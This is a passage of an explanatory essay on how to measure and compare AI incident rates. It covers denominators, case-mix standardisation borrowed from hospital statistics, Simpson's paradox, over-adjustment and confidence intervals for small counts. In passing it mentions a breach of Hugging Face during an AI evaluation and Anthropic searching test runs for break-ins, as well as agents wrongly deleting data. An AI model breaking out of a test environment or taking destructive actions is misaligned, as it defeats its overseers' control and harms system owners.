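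Tokens are a convenient denominator because developers already count them for billing, but they can distort comparisons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, warns that reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal gains in performance. If a model writes ten times as much to reach the same answers and makes the same mistakes, its incident rate per token falls by 90%. Providers also count tokens differently, so two models that process the same text can have different denominators.

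Dividing by completed tasks has a less obvious flaw, because an agent that wipes a database halfway through a job may never complete it. If the developer counts the incident but not the task, the rate is slightly too high. If it leaves unfinished tasks out of both counts, the rate omits the worst incidents. Tasks attempted would be a better unit.

Dividing incidents by agent-hours makes faster models look worse. If a new model does the same work in half the time with the same number of incidents, its incidents per hour double. A developer also has to decide whether ten agents working in parallel for an hour count as one agent-hour or ten. Ten is usually better, since each agent can go wrong separately.

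An agent decides how many consequential actions to take, so dividing incidents by those actions can give a lower rate to an agent that causes more incidents. Suppose two agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks. The first makes 1,000 deletions, 10 of them wrong, and the second makes 100 deletions, 5 of them wrong. The first agent has a lower error rate per deletion, 1% against 5%, even though it made twice as many wrong deletions on the same tasks. When a model can create its own opportunities for harm, the main rate should divide by something the model does not control, such as the number of tasks people gave it. The rate per action is still worth having because it shows how carefully the agent acts once it decides to act.

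### Three denominators in a hospital

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of a denominator for incident counts the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance, because a count alone cannot distinguish worse systems from better reporting or wider use.

A list of organisations that use AI does not help much. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes.

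Health care is his hardest case, and he proposes three possible denominators:

- Every model inference, meaning each output such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it.
- Every AI-assisted clinical decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds.
- Every patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way.

Santoro gives no figures for these, but an invented example shows how much the rates can differ. Suppose a hospital records 30 harms in a year, with 20,000 patient encounters involving AI, 100,000 AI-assisted decisions and 3 million model outputs. Its rate is 1,500 per million encounters, 300 per million decisions or 10 per million outputs. If its supplier then adds a risk score that runs in the background and nobody reads, the rate per output falls even though patients are no safer.

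Counting decisions comes closest to measuring the opportunity for harm, because decisions are the point at which AI can change a patient's care. Most electronic records do not yet log them separately, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment.

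Santoro also points out that even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would not show that AI caused them, since some patients would have done badly anyway. Showing causation would require a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians had no AI assistance.

### Do miles solve the problem for cars?

According to Santoro, autonomous vehicles are the one area of AI where the denominator problem "largely does not exist". Regulators can count crashes and miles, and he says they can compare crashes per million miles across companies, places and periods.

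Santoro is right that miles are much easier to obtain than counts of AI-assisted hiring decisions. Miles also pass the doubling test reasonably well for a single fleet that keeps driving the same routes. Using miles to compare companies is harder to defend. Suppose one company's cars average 12 miles an hour on city streets, another's average 60 on freeways, and each fleet has one crash per 10,000 hours. The first has 8.3 crashes per million miles and the second 1.7, a fivefold difference even though their hourly rates are the same. Santoro lists hours of autonomous driving and number of vehicles as alternative denominators, so someone still has to choose which to use.

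A mile on a quiet road also offers fewer chances to hit a pedestrian than a mile downtown, and dividing by miles doesn't adjust for how much of each kind of driving a company does. Disengagements per mile, which count switches from self-driving to human control, are also hard to compare because companies differ in which switches they count.

Even mileage data is less complete than Santoro's account suggests. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) had California mileage for only 48 of the 128 months they studied. They also had to decide which cars counted as autonomous, and in one part of the analysis they excluded Teslas because a human was supervising. Miles mostly work as a denominator, but they help much less with comparing companies.

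### Estimating exposure from outside

Santoro came to the subject while advising a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact. Researchers from these groups have published two ways to estimate exposure when developers do not disclose it.

Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. The best is a direct count from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, analysts combine partial sources, and if they can't do that, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, analysts using the framework give no estimate.

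Mengesha and colleagues' main example is US conversations in which people seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States. The estimate rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% to users of all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

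To estimate harm, they multiplied these conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they derived from OpenAI's published tests: 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8% from October. The result was 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the framework classified the trend as "mitigating", meaning use is growing but each use is becoming less harmful. After allowing for rough uncertainties, they gave that classification a probability of 59%.

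The example is useful because its denominator counts conversations in which this harm could occur. But the improvement in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results. The exposure estimate appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it largely cancels out and affects the yearly rate only by giving busier months more weight. More accurate user numbers would therefore hardly change the conclusion, but it could be wrong if ChatGPT behaves differently outside OpenAI's tests.

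The method also cannot rank developers, because it assumes that other companies' users and models resemble OpenAI's. Google, whose Gemini had the second-largest share, had not released a comparable figure as of May 2026. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods using the same measurements. The biases in two developers' figures usually differ, so they don't cancel out.

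Attempts at deliberate misuse are even harder to count, because attackers do not announce them and failed attacks go unreported. The framework could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Abraham and colleagues did try to construct a denominator for deepfakes. They added up the stars for eight major deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star projects that interest them. They gave each star a half-life of 24 months, so that 10,000 stars count as 5,000 after two years. After adjusting for this total and for public attention, measured by Google searches, they found that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there. The raw counts did not surge until 2023.

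The finding held with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, but those versions also relied on stars. People can star a project without ever running it, or make thousands of fake videos without starring anything. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

### How well press reports matched mandatory records

For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could check press-based data against better records because California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The researchers took monthly counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database and of collisions reported to the DMV. They then applied the same rules to each series separately, assigning each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on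 the level and trend of incidents.

The two series fell into the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, is therefore:

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is close to no agreement. The monthly counts themselves were also only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for delays in press coverage raised the correlation to no more than 0.20.

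The kappa compares the phases that two sets of records suggest. It does not compare companies or test whether miles or GitHub stars are good denominators. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the press-based database had no incidents in 46 months, which put those months in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that never appeared in the DMV series. The paper gives the total as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. If 85 is correct, the series agreed in 13 of the 39 months in which agreement was possible.

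The two sources may also have covered different vehicles, since the researchers don't mention removing Teslas and focusing on California until a later part of the study. Still, a reader who had only the press reports would have learned very little about when collisions in California were rising or falling, and dividing the number of reports by even an excellent exposure figure would not fix that.

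### Is use growing faster than incidents?

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. Their incident index averages four series: generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures about content moderation, Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and reported content, and lawsuits. For their usage index, they combine Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, ChatGPT messages, tokens, and business spending on access to models, and give spending double weight.

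From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by roughly 100% a year and the usage index by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by just over 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

The report describes its result as directional and lists several reasons for caution. The indices have only three annual data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. The incident index combines actual harms, attempts that companies blocked, and allegations in lawsuits. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and businesses have reason to keep their own AI failures quiet. The usage index mostly reflects consumer use, although the report is mainly about business agents. A falling ratio also does not show how large the risk is or how severe the worst losses could be.

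The size of the improvement also depends heavily on what goes into the ratio. When Trout and colleagues divided AI Incident Database entries by business spending, the ratio fell by 91% in two years, because spending grew 25-fold. Their only comparison within a single company divided OpenAI's moderation actions by ChatGPT messages. That ratio fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025, as actions grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold. Messages are a better-matched denominator than spending, but the number of moderation actions depends partly on how hard OpenAI looked for violations. The evidence supports the claim that usage has grown faster than recorded incidents. It is much weaker evidence that AI has become five times safer per use, and it can't be used to rank developers.

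### What developers publish now

The largest developers publish usage figures in different units. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 250 million use its voice features, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. OpenAI also releases aggregated data on how people use ChatGPT, but *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that these data cover individual plans, which leaves out the business customers who may be running agents at scale.

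Google counts Gemini users by the month, and in August it announced only that the app had more than one billion (EconoTimes, *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*, 2026). For developers who build on its models, Google reports tokens instead, at nearly 32 billion a minute, up 40% in three months (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). In its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic counts customers by how much they spend, with 11,900 above $100,000 (Rijo, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 2026).

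A reader cannot convert these figures into a common unit. Someone who opens an app once a month counts towards Google's monthly total but would appear in only one of OpenAI's weekly totals that month. Usage of 32 billion tokens could come from many people or a few, and a customer spending $100,000 might have five heavy users or 5,000 light ones.

None of these figures measures agent-hours, tasks attempted or consequential actions. They also don't separate sessions in which a model could change files or spend money from those in which it could only respond to the user. For incidents during testing, they are the wrong denominator. ChatGPT's users had no part in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, so that incident should be divided by the number of comparable test runs. Anthropic's count of the test runs it searched for break-ins is closer to a suitable denominator.

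A developer can publish users' exposure to a specific harm without releasing anyone's conversations, as OpenAI did when it reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so that share implies about 1.3 million people a week. If Google and Anthropic published the same share, measured in the same way, readers would have a common denominator for at least that harm.

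## Adjusting for different users and tasks

Even when developers count exposure in the same unit, their rates still reflect their different deployment mixes.

### How far apart the mixes are

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 analysis of 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans. About 70% of use was unrelated to work, and three quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that computer programming accounted for only 4%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was the top use, at 35%, in Anthropic's sample of a million Claude conversations from February 2026.

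Part of that nearly ninefold difference comes from what each company counted. The Claude sample included traffic from the interface programmers use to build Claude into their own software. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that consumer figures, which leave out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, probably underrepresent technical use. Anthropic's figures also vary with the products included. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that only about a sixth of conversations in the company's chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks, produced code or other technical work.

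The companies' categories don't match either. OpenAI divides use into work and non-work, while Anthropic has a third category for coursework. Readers therefore can't directly compare OpenAI's 70% for non-work use with Anthropic's figure for personal use, which was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

Because of that weekend shift, one developer's mix of tasks can change a good deal within a few days. Tax requests were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Over longer periods, technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to around 5%. Multimedia grew to 7.8%, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Comparing a developer's incident rate with its own rate a year earlier may therefore need as much adjustment as comparing it with a rival's.

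Developers have some basis for common categories. OpenAI offers downloadable data on ChatGPT use, broken down by the work activities in O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations. Anthropic also matches Claude's work conversations to occupational tasks. These categories cover only work, and an adjustment would also need the number of incidents in each.

### A ranking that reverses

Two invented developers show what a difference in mix can do. Each has 100 million sessions, divided into two strata, or categories of use.

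| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 90 million | 30 million |
| Incidents per million chats | 2 | 1 |
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 70 million |
| Incidents per million agent sessions | 40 | 30 |
| Total incidents | 580 | 2,130 |
| Incidents per million sessions of any kind | 5.8 | 21.3 |

B has a lower rate than A in both chats and agent sessions, yet its overall rate is 3.7 times as high. This is because agent sessions are far riskier than chats at both companies, and B has seven times as many agent sessions as A. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

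In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a gap into a part due to mix and a part due to rates. The part due to mix is the difference in each stratum's share times the average of the two developers' rates there, summed over the strata. The part due to rates is the difference in each stratum's rates times the average share, summed the same way. B's overall rate is 15.5 per million higher than A's. Its riskier mix adds 20.1, and its lower rates within the strata subtract 4.6.

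### Giving every developer the same mix

*Direct standardisation* calculates the rate each developer would have if they all had the same mix of use and their rates within each stratum stayed as they are. Someone chooses the common mix, and then for each developer:

standardised rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the common mix × developer's rate in the stratum)

If the common mix is half chats and half agent sessions:

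- A: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 40) = 21 per million
- B: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 30) = 15.5 per million

B's rate is now about a quarter lower than A's. Both rates are hypothetical and depend on the mix chosen. The rates would be 5.8 for A and 3.9 for B with A's mix, and 28.6 and 21.3 with B's. B's rate is lower each time because B has lower rates in both strata, but the difference ranges from 26% to 33%.

When each developer has the lower incident rate in one stratum, their ranking can depend on the mix chosen. If B had 4 incidents per million chats instead of 1, it would still have the lower standardised rate for any mix with less than 83% chats, but A would have the lower rate above that. A company choosing between them could compare them using the mix it expects to have itself, as long as the developers publish their rates for each stratum.

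### Comparing each developer with what its mix predicts

Some developers will not have usable rates for every stratum. One with few agent sessions may have had only two or three incidents in them, and another may be willing to publish only a total. *Indirect standardisation* needs just the developer's total incidents, its exposure in each stratum and a set of reference rates from elsewhere:

observed-to-expected ratio = developer's incidents ÷ sum over strata of (developer's exposure in the stratum × reference rate in the stratum)

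A ratio above 1 means that the developer had more incidents than the reference rates predict for its mix of users and tasks. Hospital statisticians use the same calculation for deaths. They call the result a standardised mortality ratio and often multiply it by 100.

Reference rates often come from the pooled records of all the developers. Together, A and B had 210 incidents in 120 million chats (1.75 per million) and 2,500 incidents in 80 million agent sessions (31.25 per million).

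- A: expected (90 × 1.75) + (10 × 31.25) = 470, so the ratio is 580 ÷ 470 = 1.23
- B: expected (30 × 1.75) + (70 × 31.25) = 2,240, so the ratio is 2,130 ÷ 2,240 = 0.95

The ratios correctly show that A had more incidents than its mix predicts and B had fewer. But B's ratio of 0.95 makes it look only slightly better than average, because B supplied 70 of the 80 million agent sessions and the pooled rate for agents is therefore mostly its own. With A's rates as the reference, B would have 2,860 expected incidents and a ratio of 0.74.

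Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) proved in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* that a hospital's ratio moves towards 1 as the hospital grows relative to the pool, because its own data make up more of the reference. The problem could be severe in AI, where a few companies account for much of the use. Reference rates from an outside source would avoid it, if they are available.

### Why two ratios should not be compared

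A's rate is 100% higher than B's in chats and 33% higher in agent sessions, so if both developers had the same mix of the two, A's rate would be at least 33% higher. Dividing A's ratio of 1.23 by B's ratio of 0.95 understates the difference, putting it at 30%.

Each ratio compares a developer's incidents with the number that the reference rates predict for that developer's own mix of customers, so two developers with identical rates can get different ratios. Suppose the reference rates are 2 incidents per million chats and 20 per million agent sessions, and Developers C and D both have rates of 4 and 20. If chats make up 90% of C's use and 10% of D's, C's ratio is about 1.47 and D's is about 1.01.

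- C: (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20) = 5.6 ÷ 3.8 = 1.47
- D: (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20) = 18.4 ÷ 18.2 = 1.01

Developers C and D both have twice the reference incident rate in chats and the reference rate in agent sessions. Chats account for 47% of C's expected incidents but only 1% of D's, so the high chat rate hardly affects D's ratio of actual to expected incidents.

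A less safe developer can get the better ratio. If D's rates rose to 5 and 25, D would be less safe than C in both strata, but its ratio would be 1.26, still below C's 1.47.

Roessler and colleagues quote Udny Yule, who wrote in 1934 that indirect standardisation "is only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". Using A's rates as the reference for B compares a single pair. The resulting ratio of 0.74 equals B's rate divided by A's after standardising both to B's mix (21.3 ÷ 28.6).

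Two developers' ratios are comparable if the developers have the same mix of users and tasks, or if each developer's rates are a constant multiple of the reference rates, for example 1.5 times the reference in every stratum. Otherwise, each ratio can be used only to compare that developer with the reference.

### Many risk factors at once

Real use is too varied for two strata. The ten most common tasks made up only 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). But combining 20 topics with five levels of autonomy, four sets of permissions and ten regions would give 4,000 strata, and a developer might have no sessions in many of them.

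Statisticians usually handle this with *logistic regression*, which estimates how much each feature of a session changes the odds of an incident:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of an incident in a session. Each x is a feature of the session, such as whether the model could delete files, and the analyst estimates each b from all the developers' sessions together.

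Suppose the model estimates that a plain chat has 2 chances in a million of an incident, that permission to delete files multiplies the odds by 10, and that running unattended doubles them. For an unattended session with permission to delete files, the log-odds are −13.12 + 2.30 + 0.69 = −10.13, which converts to 40 chances in a million. The probabilities for all of a developer's sessions add up to its expected number of incidents, which goes into the same observed-to-expected ratio as before. New York State uses a model of this kind to allow for how sick each heart surgeon's patients are.

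Regression can use continuous measurements, such as the number of minutes an agent ran alone, and it doesn't need incidents in every combination of features. But it relies on assumptions about how the features combine. The model above assumes that file permissions multiply the odds of an incident by 10 whether or not someone is watching. If permissions and a lack of supervision together multiplied the odds by 50, the model would predict too few incidents for a developer with many such sessions, and the developer's ratio would be unfairly high. An analyst can add a term for that combination, but must first suspect that it matters.

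Because there are only a few large AI developers, an analyst with access to all their sessions could also add a term for each developer to the model. This would estimate the odds of an incident at A relative to B for the same kind of session, and avoid comparing two observed-to-expected ratios. But the simplest version assumes that the relative odds are the same in every kind of session. In the worked example, A's rate is twice B's in chats and a third higher for agents, so a single figure would hide the difference between chats and agents.

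Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, combined regression with direct standardisation. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a regression model to all the patients and use it to predict each one's risk of death.
2. Sort the patients into about ten risk groups, each with roughly the same number of deaths.
3. Calculate each hospital's death rate in each group.
4. Combine those rates using the groups' shares of all patients.

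The new method was tested on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using a model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had no patients in some combinations, which makes ordinary direct standardisation unreliable. Two hospitals that were among the eight worst under direct standardisation were not among the 40 worst under the new method.

However, the new method gave nearly the same results as the observed-to-expected ratios. Comparing ratios was wrong in principle but apparently made little difference in this case. I expect the two methods to agree less when applied to AI developers, because a company that mainly sells coding agents differs from one with a consumer chatbot far more than one general hospital differs from another.

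### Difficulty that nobody recorded

Adjustment removes only the differences that someone has measured. In the worked example, B has 30 incidents per million agent sessions and A has 40. Some agents work on live systems, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to undo, and others work on test copies. Dividing the same sessions and incidents along those lines could give this:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
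|---|---|---|
| Sessions on live systems | 8 million | 28 million |
| Incidents per million | 48 | 60 |
| Sessions on test copies | 2 million | 42 million |
| Incidents per million | 8 | 10 |
| All agent sessions | 10 million | 70 million |
| Incidents per million | 40 | 30 |

B's agents now have a rate 25% higher than A's in both settings. They looked safer only because 60% of their sessions were on test copies, compared with 20% of A's. If the common mix is half chats, a quarter live systems and a quarter test copies, the standardised rates are 15 for A and 18 for B. The earlier calculation gave 21 for A and 15.5 for B, which wrongly made B look safer.

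Splitting the data further could reverse the order again, and no statistical test can rule that out. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* uses the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that any variation left after adjustment is due to quality of care.

In Anthropic's usage data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. An analyst who adjusted only for the type of output would treat these as the same kind of use, although a person has far more chances to catch a mistake in the longer conversation.

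Finer strata help, but each contains fewer incidents, so its rate is less certain. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* tracked low scores on a health check for newborns. It used only two strata, first-time mothers and all others, after discarding a fuller risk model that fitted poorly.

### Uses that only one developer serves

Standardisation also fails when a developer has no use in some stratum. Nicholl and colleagues give an example with two hospitals, one of which treats no children. That hospital's death rates for adults and elderly patients are 20% higher than the other's. But if an analyst applies national weights and leaves the children's term blank, its standardised rate is 12 deaths per 100 admissions against the other's 15, so it appears 20% better.

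Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 raises the hospital's figure from 12 to 16. The hospital then looks about 7% worse than the other one, which is the right direction but too small a difference. The difference is too small because the other hospital's rate includes children, who have a higher death rate than the average patient, and this hospital's rate does not.

Observed-to-expected ratios fail in a less visible way. Suppose B launches an agent that makes payments, which A doesn't offer, and it causes 5,000 incidents in 10 million sessions. The pooled reference rate for payment agents is B's own rate, so B's expected incidents also rise by 5,000. Its ratio becomes 7,130 ÷ 7,240 = 0.98, so B still appears slightly better than expected even though its incidents have more than tripled.

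The fairest comparison covers only the kinds of use that both developers serve, with the rest reported separately. This leaves out payment agents, which A has never sold, but no adjustment can show how A would have performed with them. A regression model will still produce a prediction by extending patterns from other kinds of session, and readers may not notice that A has no payment-agent data to support it.

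### When a label means different things

Adjustment can also turn a fair comparison into an unfair one. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with two invented hospitals that have identical patients and equally good care. Each admits 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of other illness and has 1,500 deaths. One hospital records the levels correctly. The other often records a level that is too low, so its patients look healthier than they are and the model predicts only 743 deaths. The mortality ratio, which is actual deaths as a percentage of predicted deaths, is 100 for the first hospital and 202 for the second.

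Nicholl had earlier named this the *constant risk fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a risk factor carries the same risk everywhere when it doesn't. The unadjusted comparison, 1,500 deaths against 1,500, was correct.

In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), whose method Mohammed and colleagues were criticising, called the example extreme and artificial. They argued that what matters is how far recording errors affect the ratios in practice. Their objection to the invented hospitals is reasonable, but Mohammed and colleagues had also examined real hospitals.

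A study used records from four English hospitals to test whether each risk factor had the same relationship with death at every hospital. Sex and deprivation did, but emergency admission did not. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals admitted many people as emergencies and sent them home the same day. These patients made up between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency admissions, depending on the hospital and year. Their death rate was 46 per 1,000, compared with 107 for emergency patients who stayed longer. Adjusting for emergency admission therefore makes a hospital that admits many mild cases this way look better than it should, because the adjustment overstates how ill its patients are.

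The score for other illnesses also failed the test in the first two years. As the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, the discrepancy shrank and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that recording habits had caused much of it.

Four hospitals is a small sample, and a risk factor's effect can vary between hospitals because the quality of care varies. The largest discrepancy for emergency patients was at Mid Staffordshire, where in one year their odds of death were 355% higher than the model allowed for. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that a 2009 guide based on mortality ratios listed Mid Staffordshire among the most improved hospitals, at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling". Some of the excess at Mid Staffordshire may have been due to bad care, in which case adjusting it away would have been a mistake. Mohammed and colleagues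 acknowledge that no statistical method can tell whether a discrepancy reflects bad care, and recommend "detective work" instead.

Developers' usage labels seem vulnerable to the same problem, though this is an inference from the hospital evidence. Anthropic (2026) measures autonomy, purpose and task complexity by asking Claude questions about transcripts, and OpenAI's study of ChatGPT also used automated classification. Two companies that both label sessions "high risk" may use different models, instructions and cut-offs.

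Differences in how developers classify sessions could have a large effect on the ratio of actual to expected incidents. Suppose three developers each have 10 million agent sessions. For each developer, 2 million sessions are truly high-risk and have 100 incidents per million, while the rest have 5 per million, for a total of 240 incidents. A developer that labels its sessions correctly has 240 expected incidents and a ratio of 1. One whose classifier marks 4 million sessions as high-risk has 430 expected incidents and a ratio of 0.56. One that marks only 1 million has 145 expected incidents and a ratio of 1.66. The developer that marks the most sessions as high-risk looks safest, even though all three are equally safe.

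Mohammed and colleagues identify vulnerable risk factors by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age would not, but a diagnosis might. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one labelled as having a stroke and the other as having fainted. The paper adjusts for blood-test results instead, since different hospitals should measure nearly the same values.

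Some facts about usage can be read directly from the logs, such as whether a session had permission to delete files or how long the agent ran without a message from a person. Labels such as "cybersecurity research" require more judgment. Where an adjustment needs labels, an outside body could run one classifier on every developer's transcripts, or have each developer label the same sample and publish the disagreements.

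Analysts can also repeat the hospital test. If high-risk sessions have five times as many incidents as ordinary ones at one developer and 50 times as many at another, either the labels differ or the second developer handles risky work badly. Analysts would have to read transcripts to find out which.

It also helps to publish observed and expected incidents separately. When a hospital trust's mortality ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year, *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) plotted the trust's observed and expected deaths on separate charts to investigate the rise. A ratio can rise because more patients died or because the model expected fewer deaths, and readers can't tell which from the ratio alone.

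### Whether to adjust for a developer's own choices

Developers choose much of their mix of users and tasks, so adjusting for that mix can hide the effects of good or bad choices.

Suppose two developers have identical models and customers. In 90% of sessions, the first developer's agent has to ask for confirmation before deleting anything, while the second developer's agent has to do so in only 10%. At both companies, there are 5 incidents per million sessions with confirmation and 50 per million without, so the first developer's overall rate is 9.5 per million and the second's is 45.5. If an analyst treats confirmation as part of the mix of users and tasks, and standardises to an even split between sessions with and without it, both developers get 27.5. The adjustment has removed the entire benefit of the safer design, which statisticians call *over-adjustment*.

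*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter in medical AI. The researchers gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. In one, the models saw only the question. In others, they also received retrieved reference material, a short explanation written by a clinician, or as much text as they could take in. The researchers recorded how often a model chose a wrong answer that could lead to serious harm or mismanagement.

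The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in these high-risk errors, and the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, for 8%. For errors that were both dangerous and confident, the figures were 38% and 17%. The condition explained more of the variation than any other factor measured. Condition and family together still left much of the variation unexplained, including any differences between models in the same family.

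The 45% also depends on which conditions the researchers chose. The clinicians who wrote the explanations knew the correct answers, and their text cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. In a sixth condition, which added one distracting sentence to the same text, the error rate was 3.5%. No hospital could supply such explanations for new cases. Across the other four conditions, the average error rate ranged from 9.6% to 12.0%, so the condition's share would probably have been much smaller in a study limited to realistic set-ups.

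These conditions reflect choices by whoever builds the medical product, not differences between patients. A hospital buying a finished system should not adjust for them, because good reference material is part of what it is buying. But a company choosing a model to build into its own system should adjust for them, because it will supply the reference material itself.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards in general: an analyst should adjust for them when comparing models, but not when comparing finished products.

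Adjusting for customers is more contentious. One argument for it is that a developer serving security researchers or hospitals takes on difficult but necessary work. Without adjustment, that developer would look worse than a rival that turns such customers away, and it could improve its rate by turning them away too. Another argument is that buyers need a rate for work like their own.

However, a developer decides whom to sell to and what to let them do. If it lets any customer run an unattended agent with access to payments, the resulting harm is partly a consequence of that decision. If a regulator is deciding whether the company should have offered the product so widely, adjusting for reckless customers would remove harm that the regulator needs to count. Benchmarks that compare self-driving cars with human drivers on similar roads involve the same trade-off, because a company gets no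 credit for avoiding dangerous roads.

Autonomy is harder to classify because users and developers both influence it. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About a third of the gap came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest came from people delegating more when producing the same kinds of output. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet, so Anthropic suggested that the product probably matters more than the model.

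But people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the gap doesn't show how much the product's design changed their behaviour. Adjusting for autonomy would remove the risk added by a design that encourages people to stop checking the agent's work, while leaving it out would count against a developer whose customers had already decided not to check. An analyst could publish one set of rates adjusted for users and tasks alone, and another adjusted for autonomy as well. If B is safer than A in both, the ranking doesn't depend on whether autonomy is included. If the order changes, readers would need evidence about why people delegate, such as a trial that assigns similar users to different default settings.

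## Telling a real difference from chance

Even a well-adjusted incident rate partly reflects chance. If a developer's agents cause an average of three incidents a year, and its models, customers and safeguards never change, it will have exactly three incidents in only 22% of years, none in 5%, and six or more in 8%. A journalist comparing a quiet year with a bad one could therefore report a large change in safety when there had been none.

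These percentages come from the *Poisson distribution*, which describes counts of events that have many independent chances to occur but are very unlikely each time. Its standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies, is the square root of the expected count. If the expected count is 3, the standard deviation is 1.7, or 58% of the count. If it is 300, the standard deviation is 17, or 6%. The precision of a rate in percentage terms therefore depends on the number of incidents, so a rate based on three incidents in a million runs is no more precise in those terms than one based on three in a thousand.

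### A range for a small count

Anthropic's July search of its own transcripts found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. A *95% confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time. For a Poisson count of three, the upper end is 8.77, the expected count at which three or fewer incidents would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is 0.62, the expected count at which three or more would happen 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 141,006 gives an interval of 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000.

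The interval allows only for chance. It doesn't allow for incidents that the search missed, and this search did miss one.

| Incidents found | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

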